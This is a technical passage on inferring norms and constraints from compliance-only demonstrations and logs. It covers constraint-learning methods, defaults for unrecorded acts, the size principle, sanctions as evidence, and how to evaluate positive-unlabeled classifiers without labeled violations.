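The distance threshold has the same role as π. At zero, the method forbids nearly everything the demonstrators didn't do, and at a very high threshold it forbids almost nothing. Peng and Billard describe the threshold as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. They consider a choice like this generally unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the same demonstrations.

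In a task with a simulated cheetah, they assumed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were reliably forbidden, and chose the matching distance, 2.6. This assumes that π, the share of permitted states in that pool, was at most about 0.2. If only half of 1,000 such states were forbidden, at least 300 of the 800 that the method selected would be permitted.

Distance is also a poor guide when a single detail decides whether an act is permitted. Peng and Billard rescaled each of the cheetah's 18 state features to a standard deviation of 1. At that scale, the two values of an evenly split yes-or-no field are 2 apart. If that field records whether someone is in the bathroom, entering an occupied bathroom is only 2 away from entering an empty one. With a threshold of 2.6, the method would not select entering the occupied bathroom as reliably forbidden.

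Both methods use sequences as evidence, but they only learn which individual states or actions to avoid. They couldn't learn a rule about a whole sequence, such as a ban on splitting a large refund into five small ones.

### Simulating better alternatives

Peng and Billard's policies explore by trial and error, which is safe in a simulator but may not be elsewhere. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) introduced Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method that learns constraints from compliant demonstrations alone. It first uses the demonstrations to learn how actions change the situation. Then it takes stretches of 24 steps, creates 64 randomly altered versions of the actions in each stretch, and simulates the results. It keeps the versions that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's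 actions and trains a network to score them as forbidden.

The comparison includes an estimate of the reward still to come after the last simulated step. Without that estimate, a robot that sprints for 24 steps and then falls over might look like an improvement. The total value of an alternative of H steps is

$$J = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H V^*$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V\* is the most reward anyone could still earn from the final state without violating the constraint, or minus infinity if a violation has become unavoidable.

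Zhang and colleagues prove that an alternative with a higher J than the demonstrator's own actions must contain a violation. The proof assumes that the demonstrator found the best permitted course of action. If the alternative's H steps were all permitted, then following them with the best permitted continuation would be a permitted course of action that earns more than the demonstrator did, which contradicts the assumption.

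The proof also requires the true reward, an exact simulation and the exact V\*. CF-KKT has to learn the last two from data, so Zhang and colleagues checked its selections on five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the alternatives it kept contained a real violation. But the conditions were favorable, since two of the tasks rewarded speed and had a speed limit as the constraint, so most improvements involved speeding.

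Human demonstrators rarely find the best permitted actions. If clerks process a refund in six steps because they don't know about a permitted four-step process, the shorter process will look forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts that its own method will make the same kind of mistake, by learning constraints that make poor demonstrations appear optimal.

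The proof also shows only that at least one step in the alternative is a violation, while CF-KKT raises the average score of all the alternative's steps. In the five tasks, 75% to 100% of the states in the selected alternatives were violations, so this did little harm. It would do more harm if a sequence contained one forbidden act and 23 harmless ones.

To decide where the forbidden region ends, CF-KKT uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe what the best permitted choice looks like. If a small change would increase the demonstrator's reward but the demonstrator doesn't make it, a constraint must be blocking it, so the demonstrator is right at the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested each source of evidence separately on recorded robot moves, some permitted and some forbidden. This is the share of moves that each version permitted:

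| Task | Truly permitted | Alternatives only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant robot, joint-speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopping robot, foot-angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Cheetah robot, position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walking robot, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The simulated alternatives alone were good for ranking moves by how likely they were to be forbidden, but the resulting network labeled every move as forbidden. With the KKT conditions alone, the network labeled too few moves as forbidden on four of the five tasks. Using both brought the share of moves labeled as forbidden closest to the true share on average, but that share was still too high on every task.

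Zhang and colleagues also tested CF-KKT on four mazes and measured how well the learned forbidden region overlapped the true one. They divided the area that both regions cover by the area that either covers. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that was also given behavior that might violate the constraint.

These scores depend on an assumed region size. For every method, Zhang and colleagues counted the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden, which amounts to setting π at 0.85. The scores therefore show whether a method locates the region correctly, but not whether it can estimate the region's size. If half of a maze were off-limits, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.3. CF-KKT scored 0.82 on the maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, which is possible only if the obstacle covers between 12% and 18% of the map, so 15% was a good guess for that maze.

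If the general form of a norm is known, the learner needs much less data. Zhang and colleagues applied a related method, also based on the KKT conditions, to a single demonstration, specifying in advance that the constraint was a wall at an unknown position. The true position was −3. The method estimated −2.98 for the cheetah robot and −2.05, which was too strict, for an ant robot. A firm might similarly know that refunds above some amount need approval and only have to find the amount.

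### States from which a violation is unavoidable

Even with perfect data, a method of this kind can forbid more than the norm does. Suppose a company requires its staff to be at their desks by 9:00, and everyone in the log takes a 30-minute bus ride to work. Being at home at 8:40 breaks no rule, but it makes lateness unavoidable, so nobody who obeys the rule is at home then. A log of punctual staff therefore contains neither lateness nor anything that makes it unavoidable, and the method can forbid both.

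Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that this happens in general. The *backward reachable tube* consists of all violations and every state from which no available action can prevent one. They first prove that banning the whole tube leads to the same best behavior as banning only the violations. Avoiding violations requires staying out of the tube, because entering it leads to a violation, and staying out is enough because the tube contains every violation. It is therefore impossible to tell from compliant demonstrations which ban the demonstrators had in mind.

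Qadri and colleagues then prove that the standard procedure learns the larger set. They assume that demonstrators sometimes visit every state outside the tube, and that a policy without constraints visits every state. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the score

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\text{policy's share of visits to } s}{\text{demonstrators' share of visits to } s}$$

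The score is the pool's share divided by the demonstrators' share. It is infinite inside the tube, where the demonstrators' share is zero, and finite everywhere else. A PU classifier that compares the two shares would therefore mark the same set as forbidden.

The extra prohibitions don't rule out any on-time journey for staff who take the bus, since they can't be at home at 8:40 and still be on time. But the tube depends on what people are able to do. A colleague who lives at the same distance and cycles in 15 minutes can stay at home until 8:45, and the learned constraint wrongly forbids the last 15 minutes before then. Someone who needs 50 minutes on foot can still be at home at 8:20 and pass the check, even though it is already too late, so that person also has to plan ahead.

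Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They used about 200 demonstration tasks, with an agile version of the car and a sluggish one. The learned regions resembled the tubes they had calculated, and the sluggish car's region was larger. The effect is hard to see in earlier studies that used agile machines, as they often did, because a machine that can stop or turn away almost instantly has a tube hardly larger than the obstacle.

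As a possible remedy, they suggest learning a separate constraint for each of several machines with different abilities and forbidding only what all these constraints forbid. If the office had logs from both bus passengers and cyclists, it would forbid being at home only after 8:45.

### When the assumed reward is wrong

All of these inferences depend on what people wanted. Suppose the lawn is open but wet, and people dislike wet shoes as much as eight extra steps. The shortcut then feels like 18 steps and the path like 14, so the path is about 55 times as popular. These are the chances that all 20 people take the path:

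| Explanation | Chance that all 20 take the path |
|---|---|
| Lawn open, people care only about steps | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Lawn open, people also dislike wet shoes | 0.70 |
| Lawn forbidden | 1 |

A program whose reward counts only steps leaves out the second explanation. It compares only the first and third, and assigns a probability close to 1 to the lawn being forbidden. With the right reward, it would compare 0.70 with 1, which is very weak evidence. A delivery robot that learned from this record would go around the lawn even though it can cross wet grass without any problem.

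More records of the same 20 people would only make the program more confident in its mistake. A larger group might correct it, because about 1 person in 56 would cross the lawn despite the wet grass, and one permitted crossing is enough to refute the ban. But if people disliked wet shoes as much as 12 extra steps, only about 1 in 3,000 would cross. Records from dry days would help much more, because people would then have no wet shoes to avoid, but any rule against crossing would still apply.

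A wrong reward can also make the program miss a real prohibition. Suppose a route through a rose garden is two steps longer than the path, and staff would happily take it for the view if a rule didn't forbid it. If the reward counts only steps, the program predicts that staff would avoid the garden even without a rule, so it doesn't infer a prohibition from their absence.

Learning the reward from the same demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* notes, many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behavior. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, one of which an agent may take at most 75% of the time. If the agent takes it exactly that often, nobody can tell from its behavior how strongly it prefers that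 action, because the constraint would prevent it from taking the action more often even if the reward were larger.

Sometimes the learner should pick up a user's dislikes. In one of Peng and Billard's experiments, a robot arm could move at up to 0.58 meters per second in each direction, but an imagined user wanted it to stay below 0.19 meters per second in one of them. The method learned these preferred speeds as limits, and its forbidden region overlapped the intended one by 0.87. This result is right for a robot that serves this user, but a norm classifier that learned the same limits would treat one person's preference as a prohibition for everyone.

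Small errors in the reward can also matter. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. On the five robot tasks, this raised the average number of violations to about two to six times its previous level. The KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes when behavior changes slightly, and a network can get those changes wrong even when it predicts the reward itself well. Training the network to match these changes too reduced violations on all five tasks. But this training used the formula for the true reward, and nobody has such a formula for what a clerk wants.

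## What to assume about acts that no one has recorded

Suppose the firm's clerks may waive a late fee for a customer in distress, but the software that fills the log has no code for waivers. The pool, which comes from recorded calls, contains 50 waivers, but the log can't contain any. Weighting can't correct this, so the firm has to decide what to assume about acts the log can't record.

*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) describes two defaults. *Residual prohibition* forbids any act that nobody has expressly permitted, while *natural liberty* permits any act that nobody has expressly forbidden.

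Comparing an act's share of the log with its share of the pool already applies residual prohibition to acts in the pool, since any that never appear in the log score zero. Natural liberty permits whatever is not prohibited, so it needs a source of prohibitions, such as a rulebook. A firm that adopted natural liberty with only a log would permit everything.

Residual prohibition makes sense when a mistake can't be undone. Its errors are also easier to notice than those of natural liberty, because a clerk who can't waive a fee will complain, whereas a customer whose address leaks may never find out. Natural liberty is useful because people keep meeting new situations. Gaus and Nichols (2017) argue in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* that moral systems based on it are well suited to exploring the new circumstances that arise in open societies. If the firm introduces a payment app, residual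 prohibition would forbid every act involving the app in the first week, because none would have been recorded yet.

### Which default people adopt

Whether people assume that an unmentioned act is allowed or forbidden depends on how they learned the rules. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted this from the way teachers pick examples. A helpful teacher who knows the rules mentions whatever the learner most needs to hear. A learner who hears only prohibitions can therefore assume that everything else is allowed, and one who hears only permissions can assume that everything else is forbidden. Their experiments confirmed both predictions.

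Stegall and colleagues repeated the test with 80 adults, who read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that "has only two rules". Half read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice must not. Everyone then rated from 1 to 6 how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions.

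People who were told that the book had only two rules could easily infer residual prohibition, since permission to visit two barns would be pointless if mice could go anywhere. Permissions had a weaker effect in two experiments by Gaus and Nichols, with 114 and 49 people. Those who learned prohibitions leaned clearly toward natural liberty, but the answers of those who learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance.

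When people learned one rule of each kind, they still tended toward natural liberty. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants would have expected a specific rule if mice had to stay out of the green barn. However, Nichols and Gaus found that the tendency toward natural liberty weakened when the act could cause harm.

Adults and children drew different conclusions from obligations. When 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, they rated going into the green barn 4.02 for "permissible" and 2.68 for "forbidden", so they leaned toward assuming that an act the rules didn't mention was allowed. Of 33 children aged four to six who heard the same rules, 23 said that going into the green barn was not okay.

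Nobody compiled the firm's compliance log to teach the rules, and it omits waivers only because the software has no code for them, so their absence is not evidence that they are forbidden. Because the log looks like a list of permissions, someone who read it as a lesson would probably adopt residual prohibition, the assumption that any act not expressly permitted is forbidden. That assumption would be reasonable for a list of approved transactions that its author meant to be complete.

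### How a few examples favor a narrow rule

A log can support residual prohibition without a teacher if its records are a random sample of what the rule allows. Suppose the firm's software offers 100 kinds of transaction. Clerks may perform either all 100 or only the 25 that involve payments, and the log so far contains n records, all of payments. If each record is a random draw from the permitted kinds, any particular payment has a 1 in 25 chance of being drawn under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the wide one. The records therefore favor the narrow rule by

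$$\frac{(1/25)^n}{(1/100)^n} = 4^n$$

After five records, the odds are 1,024 to 1. In general, by the *size principle*, n examples that all fit a narrow rule favor it over a rule k times as wide by a factor of kⁿ. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of a friend who picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting less than 6. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but they favor the six-sided die over it by (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1.

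The learner can average the predictions of all the candidate rules, weighted by their probabilities, instead of committing to one rule. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model that does this. If the firm initially considers the two rules equally likely, the chance that clerks may perform an unrecorded non-payment transaction is 1/(1 + 4ⁿ) after n records, which is 20% after one record, 6% after two and 0.1% after five. A single record of a permitted non-payment transaction would rule out the narrow rule.

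Comparing shares uses the same inference but measures a rule's width by how often people perform the acts it allows. Address disclosures make up 200 of the 1,000 acts in the firm's pool, so a rule allowing them would be 1.25 times as wide as one allowing only the other 800. Twenty random log records without a disclosure favor the ban by 1.25²⁰, or about 87 to 1.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) used the size principle to explain how people learn moral distinctions, but its examples were violations. According to a blog post called *Learning social rules* (2016), people in the experiments saw cases in which someone did something that caused an outcome, and were told that this broke a rule. They applied the rule to other acts that caused such outcomes, but not to failures to prevent one. To teach them that the rule also covered omissions, the experimenters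 had to include omissions among the examples.

The size principle favors a narrow permission when the examples are permitted acts and a narrow prohibition when they are violations. A classifier that learns from compliance alone will therefore tend to forbid more unrecorded acts than one that learns from violations.

The size principle can't fully explain these judgments. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single violation was enough for people to infer that a rule covered only acts. Under the size principle, one example favors the narrow rule by only 2 to 1 if causing an outcome and allowing it are equally common. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have already learned that most rules are about acts and expect the same of a new one. A firm could similarly check how widely its known rules apply before guessing the scope of an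 unknown one.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle by varying how wide the narrow rule was. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, where roughly a third of each group wore a particular item of clothing, such as a ribbon. A video pointed out four wearers, all from the same group, and said that each was breaking a rule. The adults then judged whether the rule also applied to a wearer from the other group. The middle column gives the odds from the size principle, treating the four examples as independent draws:

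| Share of islanders in the sampled group | Odds that the rule covers only that group | Judgments that it also covers the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 71% |

People's judgments moved in the predicted direction but much less than the odds did. At 625 to 1, people should almost never have extended the rule to the other group, but they did so in more than a quarter of judgments. Partington and colleagues interpret this as a possible bias toward rules that apply to everyone. In a second study, with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also responded to the size of the group, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless.

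*Learning social rules* accepts narrow readings of arbitrary rules and even of legal ones, but argues that people should extend moral rules to new cases by asking what the rules are for. If the ban on reading out addresses protects customers from people who might harm them, it also covers texting an address, even if no record mentions a text. Purposes can widen permissions too. If clerks may waive a fee to help a customer in distress, they can presumably also extend a payment deadline. But a classifier can't extend rules this way unless its data include the rules' purposes.

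May points out that people often wrong one another through omissions, such as not paying debts or not answering emails. A compliance log is especially poor evidence about omissions because it lists only what people did. If a clerk fails to warn a customer about an obvious scam, the software doesn't record that failure.

### When somebody picks the examples for convenience

The 4ⁿ calculation assumed that the records were random draws from everything the rule allows. Suppose instead that a supervisor needs five examples and takes them from the payments desk because it is next to her office. All five would be payments under either rule, so they are no evidence for the narrow one. A program that applied the size principle anyway would favor the narrow rule, which forbids the other 75 kinds of transaction, by 1,024 to 1.

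Records can fail this assumption even without such a bias. Suppose an auditor picks five transactions without knowing whether they are permitted, and then clears all five. If all five are payments, that reflects only the auditor's selection and is no evidence about the rest. Researchers call this *weak sampling*. Under *strong sampling*, somebody draws the examples from a set already known to have the relevant property. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* gives the example of a teacher who looks up which animals produce a certain substance and picks two of them at random. If the two are a dog and a wolf, the evidence favors "canines" over "all mammals" by almost 20,000 to 1.

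People take this difference into account. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which learners saw matching examples but tended to generalize differently depending on whether the person choosing the examples knew the word. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* contrasts strong sampling with teaching, where the teacher also considers what the learner will conclude. A training manual writer who wanted to convey that all 100 transactions are allowed would probably include at least one that isn't a payment.

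The firm usually won't know exactly how its examples came about, but it can allow for the doubt. Let w be the chance that the records would all have been payments whichever rule is true. The odds for the narrow rule then fall from kⁿ to

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)\,k^{-n}}$$

If w is 10%, five records favor the narrow rule by 9.9 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. Adding more records can't raise the odds above 1/w, which here is 10 to 1.

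The same reasoning gives a default for the waivers. Suppose the firm thinks, before looking at the log, that 80% of the kinds of act in its pool are permitted, so the odds that waivers are permitted start at 4 to 1. If a permitted kind of act has a 10% chance of never being logged, the absence of waivers from a long log lowers those odds to 0.4 to 1, a 29% chance. If half of all permitted kinds leave no record, the odds fall to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. With a cut-off of one half, the firm should forbid waivers in the first case and permit them in the second.

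The firm can estimate w from its own rulebook. If 40 kinds of act in the pool are expressly permitted and six of them never appear in the log, w is about 15%. That estimate may be too low for acts the rulebook doesn't list, because staff probably record listed acts more reliably.

The default should also depend on the harm an act could do, as it did for participants in Nichols and Gaus's experiments. If wrongly permitting an act is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the cut-off is again 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds were only 4 to 1, so the firm should forbid any such act missing from the log, whatever w is. A firm can therefore reasonably permit unlogged waivers and forbid unlogged disclosures.

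### Using sanctions as evidence

Even if an act never appears in the log, people may have seen it and reacted. Researchers who build software agents have long used such reactions. In work published in 2010 and 2013, Savarimuthu and colleagues had agents watch for signs of punishment and infer the norm from the situations in which punishment occurred. This method works only if some agents violate the norm. Oren and Meneguzzi's method relies on compliance instead, because it looks for states that agents always avoid on the way to their goals. They extended it to handle violations, but the extension required too much memory to be practical.

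*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) combines the two kinds of evidence. Its agents move through a network of locations, and an observer knows which routes each agent could have taken. A norm may require or forbid visiting a location, either on every journey or only after the agent has passed through some other location. For every possible norm, the observer compares how likely each observed journey would be if the norm existed with how likely it would be if there were no norms, and updates the odds of the norm. The calculation allows for unpunished violations and for punishments unrelated to any norm.

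To see how the evidence adds up, suppose there are three equally good routes and one of them passes through a courtyard. Without a norm, a third of travelers would use the courtyard. With a ban, suppose 5% still would and half of those would be punished, while 1% of innocent journeys also draw a punishment. The possible observations then change the odds as follows:

- A journey that avoids the courtyard favors the ban by 0.95 to 0.67, or about 1.4 to 1.
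- A punished journey through the courtyard favors the ban by about 7.5 to 1.
- An unpunished journey through the courtyard counts against the ban by about 13 to 1.

A single punishment therefore provides as much evidence of the ban as nearly six compliant journeys. Enough compliant journeys can still settle whether the ban exists, since 20 journeys that all avoid the courtyard favor the ban by more than 1,000 to 1. But this depends on knowing that the courtyard was an equally good route.

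Cranefield and colleagues tested an observer that watched other agents and then followed the ten norms it considered most likely. When violations were rare, so that nearly all the evidence was compliance, the observer behaved compliantly at least 70% of the time in societies with many norms and up to 99% in societies with few. It may not have identified every norm it obeyed, because an agent can comply with a norm it doesn't know about if its plans never conflict with it. When agents did break norms and the observer could see the punishments, it found substantially more of the norms than it did when violations were rare.

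A firm can use its disciplinary records in the same way. The absence of punishment is also evidence, though each unpunished act is much weaker evidence than a punished one. Suppose managers punish one violation in ten, about the rate at which Reddit's moderators removed violations. A waiver then goes unpunished 90% of the time if waivers are forbidden, and every time if they are permitted. Fifty unpunished waivers favor permission by about 190 to 1, which would outweigh their absence from the log.

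A lack of punishment suggests that an act is allowed only if managers would notice the act. If customers never learn that a clerk has disclosed their addresses, 200 disclosures may go unpunished even though the norm forbids them all, and the firm would wrongly conclude that disclosure is allowed. Punishment, like logging, is selective, and some kinds of violation may have no chance of being punished.

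### A learner that forbids whatever it has not seen

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, take residual prohibition about as far as it can go. Their program watches others who follow the norms and applies two rules to every situation it sees:

1. If everyone takes the same action in a situation, that action is obligatory there. If people take different actions, all of those actions are permitted.
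2. Any action that nobody takes is forbidden, unless the program receives an instruction or other evidence to the contrary.

The test setting was a simulated supermarket with norms against shoplifting, collisions and standing too close to other shoppers. In one task, the program had to walk to the shopping baskets, using 1,000 demonstrations from a second program that had trained with penalties for breaking norms. The program being tested completed the task almost every time from the start and never broke a norm. An ordinary learning program needed about 1,500 attempts to do comparably well. On the full shopping task, an ordinary program sometimes committed more than 50 violations in a single attempt early in training.

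The program has a clean record because it can choose only actions that somebody has taken in the same situation without a violation. It can't break a norm as long as every action has its intended result, so the record doesn't show that it learned the norms. It treated a single move as obligatory in 278 (80%) of the 349 locations where it had to choose a move. These can't all be real supermarket rules about which way to walk. The demonstrator had learned one good move for most locations, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that such "obligations" may only be the best actions.

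The program can relax its rules as it gets data on more people. If a second shopper turns left where the first went straight on, both moves become permitted. It can also compare trips to find what they have in common. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that shoppers must take a basket, put food in it, pay and go to the exit. Paying for food is a norm, but taking food is just the purpose of the trip, so a customer who leaves without buying anything has done nothing wrong.

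Residual prohibition works less well when actions can go wrong. If another shopper bumps the program's cart into an aisle that no demonstrator entered, every action there is forbidden, including going back. Scheutz and Little suggest using the more general obligations to find a way out, or consulting a source of common-sense knowledge to judge whether the situation violates a norm. A firm could instead refer unrecorded acts to a supervisor and store each answer, which would gradually fill the gaps its software leaves in the log.

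## Testing the classifier without labeled violations

The usual way to test a classifier is to run it on acts whose status is already known and count the mistakes. The firm knows the status of permitted acts only. If it keeps part of the log out of training, though, it can measure two things:

- T, the share of held-out log records that the classifier permits. If the log is a random sample, T is also the share of all permitted acts that it permits, known as *recall*, and 1 − T is the rate of wrongful prohibition.
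- q, the share of the pool that the classifier permits.

Neither figure measures how many violations the classifier permits. The rate of wrongful permission, W, also depends on π, as do overall accuracy and *precision*, the fraction of "permitted" verdicts that are correct.

### Comparing classifiers without π

Lee and Liu, in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, proposed a score in 2003 that avoids π. Acts that are permitted and that the classifier also permits make up πT of the pool. They also make up q times the precision, so the two products are equal. Multiplying both by T and rearranging gives

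$$\frac{T^2}{q} = \frac{\text{precision} \times T}{\pi}$$

Because π is the same for every classifier tested on the pool, the classifier with the highest T²/q also has the highest product of precision and recall.

Lee and Liu used the score to choose settings for a program that picked out newsgroup posts on one topic. With 30% of the positive posts unlabeled, the chosen settings gave an average F₁ of 0.754, compared with 0.757 for the best settings in hindsight. Choosing settings by the sum of the two apparent error rates, (1 − T) + q, gave an average F₁ of 0.646.

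But each topic made up only about 5% of those posts, whereas most of a compliance pool is permitted. Suppose 95% of it is:

| Rule | T²/q | T − q |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| Catches every violation but forbids 5% of permitted acts | 1.00 | 0.048 |
| Permits everything | 1.00 | 0 |

By the Lee–Liu score, the second rule is no better than having no rule. T − q, which is highest when the sum of the apparent error rates is lowest, clearly separates the two cases. It equals (1 − π)(T − W), so it can also be used to rank classifiers without knowing π. Ranking by T − q means counting one wrongful permission as π/(1 − π) times as bad as one wrongful prohibition, which is 19 times here. A firm that weighs these errors differently needs an estimate of π.

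### What a known π adds

With π, the missing rates follow by subtraction, as Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show:

$$W = \frac{q - \pi T}{1 - \pi} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{q}$$

Suppose a classifier permits 95% of held-out records from a random log and 80% of the pool. If π is 0.8, W is 20% and precision is 95%. If the firm knows only that π is between 0.74 and 0.86, the formula gives a W of 37% at the low end and a negative W at the high end. W can't be negative, so π can't exceed q/T, which is 0.84 here. (Bekker and Davis print this inequality the wrong way round.) The firm can conclude only that W is between 0 and 37% and that precision is between 88% and 100%.

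Sampling error in T also matters, because the formula for W multiplies it by π/(1 − π). With 1,000 held-out records, the 95% interval for T is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so W is uncertain by 5 points if π is 0.8 and by 26 if π is 0.95. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) turns both kinds of uncertainty into upper and lower limits on a classifier's performance. In a test with 1,000 labeled positives and 39,000 unlabeled examples, the limits closely followed the true curves, though they were wider for precision than for error rates.

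AUC needs a correction too. If the firm treats the whole pool as forbidden, a perfect ranking gets an apparent AUC of only 0.60 when π is 0.8, because most of the "forbidden" acts are really permitted. The formula from Jain and colleagues subtracts π/2 from the apparent AUC and divides by 1 − π, which recovers the true AUC of 1. This correction can't change which of two models has the higher AUC. Claesen and colleagues do report a reversal when the assumed share of hidden positives rises from 0 to 10%, with the two models' AUCs going from 72.5% and 73.2% to 75.5% and 74.7%. The formula would give 75.0% and 75.8%, so the reversal probably comes from another part of their procedure.

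Choosing a model by its accuracy can go badly wrong. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, give an example where labeled records are a tenth of the data. If all the others are treated as negative, the most "accurate" threshold classifies nearly everything as negative and appears to be right 90% of the time. A firm that chose its threshold this way would forbid nearly everything. Across 14 biomedical datasets, uncorrected estimates were too high for accuracy and too low for F₁. Correcting them with estimates of π and the log's contamination removed most of the error, but the results were still slightly optimistic. Ramola and colleagues recommend reporting the corrected and uncorrected figures together, along with the estimates of π and contamination.

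### A selective log spoils the test too

All of this assumes that the held-out records are a random sample of permitted acts. If the log over-represents some kinds of permitted acts, the held-out records will too.

The classifier the firm trained on its selective log forbids closures of dead customers' accounts. These closures are 2% of the log, so they are also about 2% of the held-out records, and the firm measures a wrongful prohibition rate of 2%. The true rate is 200 of the 800 permitted acts in the pool, or 25%. Holding out more records would still give a rate of about 2%, because the log underrepresents these closures.

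The same log also misleads a firm that is choosing between rules:

| Rule | T²/q, random log | T²/q, selective log | T − q, random log | T − q, selective log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid only disclosures | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Forbid disclosures and closures | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Permit everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

On the selective log, the rule that stops staff from closing accounts scores best on both measures. If the firm knows that π is 0.8, it can tell that something is wrong, because the rule's calculated precision is 131% and its W is −92%. But if the firm uses 0.61, the estimate from the same log, precision is 100% and W is 0, so the classifier looks almost perfect. Weighting the held-out records by inverse propensity would bring T back to 0.75 if the propensities are right.

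Contamination usually makes a good classifier look worse. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 records in an otherwise random log are disclosures. The rule that forbids only disclosures makes no mistakes, but it appears to prohibit 3% of permitted acts and permit 12% of forbidden ones. Jain and colleagues correct for this too. With β again as the truly permitted fraction of the log,

$$T_{\text{true}} = \frac{(1-\pi)T - (1-\beta)q}{\beta - \pi} \qquad\qquad W = \frac{\beta q - \pi T}{\beta - \pi}$$

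With β = 0.97, these give the correct values of 100% and 0, again provided the violations in the log are a fair sample.

### What the 2025 benchmark changed

Many PU papers avoid these difficulties by choosing their models with the help of true labels, which a real user wouldn't have. According to Wang and colleagues, whose 2025 benchmark compared 17 methods, PU-Bench does this as well. Their own benchmark used four datasets, two of photographs and two smaller ones of digits and letters. For each method they tried randomly chosen settings, picked the best on held-out data by one of three criteria, and measured the result on a test set with true labels. The criteria were:

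- *Proxy accuracy*, 2πT + (1 − q), which exceeds true accuracy by exactly π, so the model with the highest value is also the most accurate.
- *Proxy AUC*, which treats the pool as negative and doesn't need π.
- Accuracy on the true labels, for comparison.

The choice of criterion made a small difference to some methods and a huge one to others. These are test accuracies on one of the photograph tasks:

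| Method | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by proxy AUC | Chosen by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk estimator, corrected | 85.9% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| VPU | 84.9% | 65.7% | 85.8% |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% |

Holistic-PU was no better than chance unless its settings were chosen using true labels, so its published results may be of little use to a firm without labeled violations. VPU, by contrast, scored 65.7% because the version chosen by proxy AUC ranked the photographs slightly better than the other versions did but put the cut-off in the wrong place. A firm should therefore use proxy AUC if it wants a ranking and proxy accuracy if it wants yes-or-no verdicts.

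The benchmark also changed which methods ranked highest. Earlier comparisons had taken methods designed for separately collected labeled and unlabeled data and tested them on unlabeled pools from which the labeled positives had been removed, a mismatch that Wang and colleagues call *internal label shift*. With settings chosen by proxy accuracy, putting copies of the labeled examples back into the pool moved a method called Dist-PU from tenth place to first on the same photograph task, and the unbiased risk estimator from thirteenth to sixth. But the correction lowered Dist-PU's accuracy on two other tasks, from 73.5% to 72.6% on one with the same photographs and from 64.0% to 60.4% on one with different photographs.

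Internal label shift affects testing as well as training. If the firm moves half of its 800 permitted acts into the log, a perfect rule permits 67% of the remaining pool, and proxy accuracy minus π comes to 113%. To get the correct result of 100%, the firm has to calculate q, the share of acts the rule permits, from the log and the pool together, which makes q 80%.

The benchmark gives no guidance on selective logs, because every positive in it had the same chance of being labeled. Half of the test examples in the first photograph task were positive, which is also far from typical of compliance data.

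### Auditing a few hundred acts

A human audit avoids most of these assumptions. The firm should sample separately from the acts its classifier labels forbidden and those it labels permitted. If the classifier labels 2% of acts forbidden, a single random sample of 400 acts would contain only about eight of them, too few to estimate how often that label is wrong.

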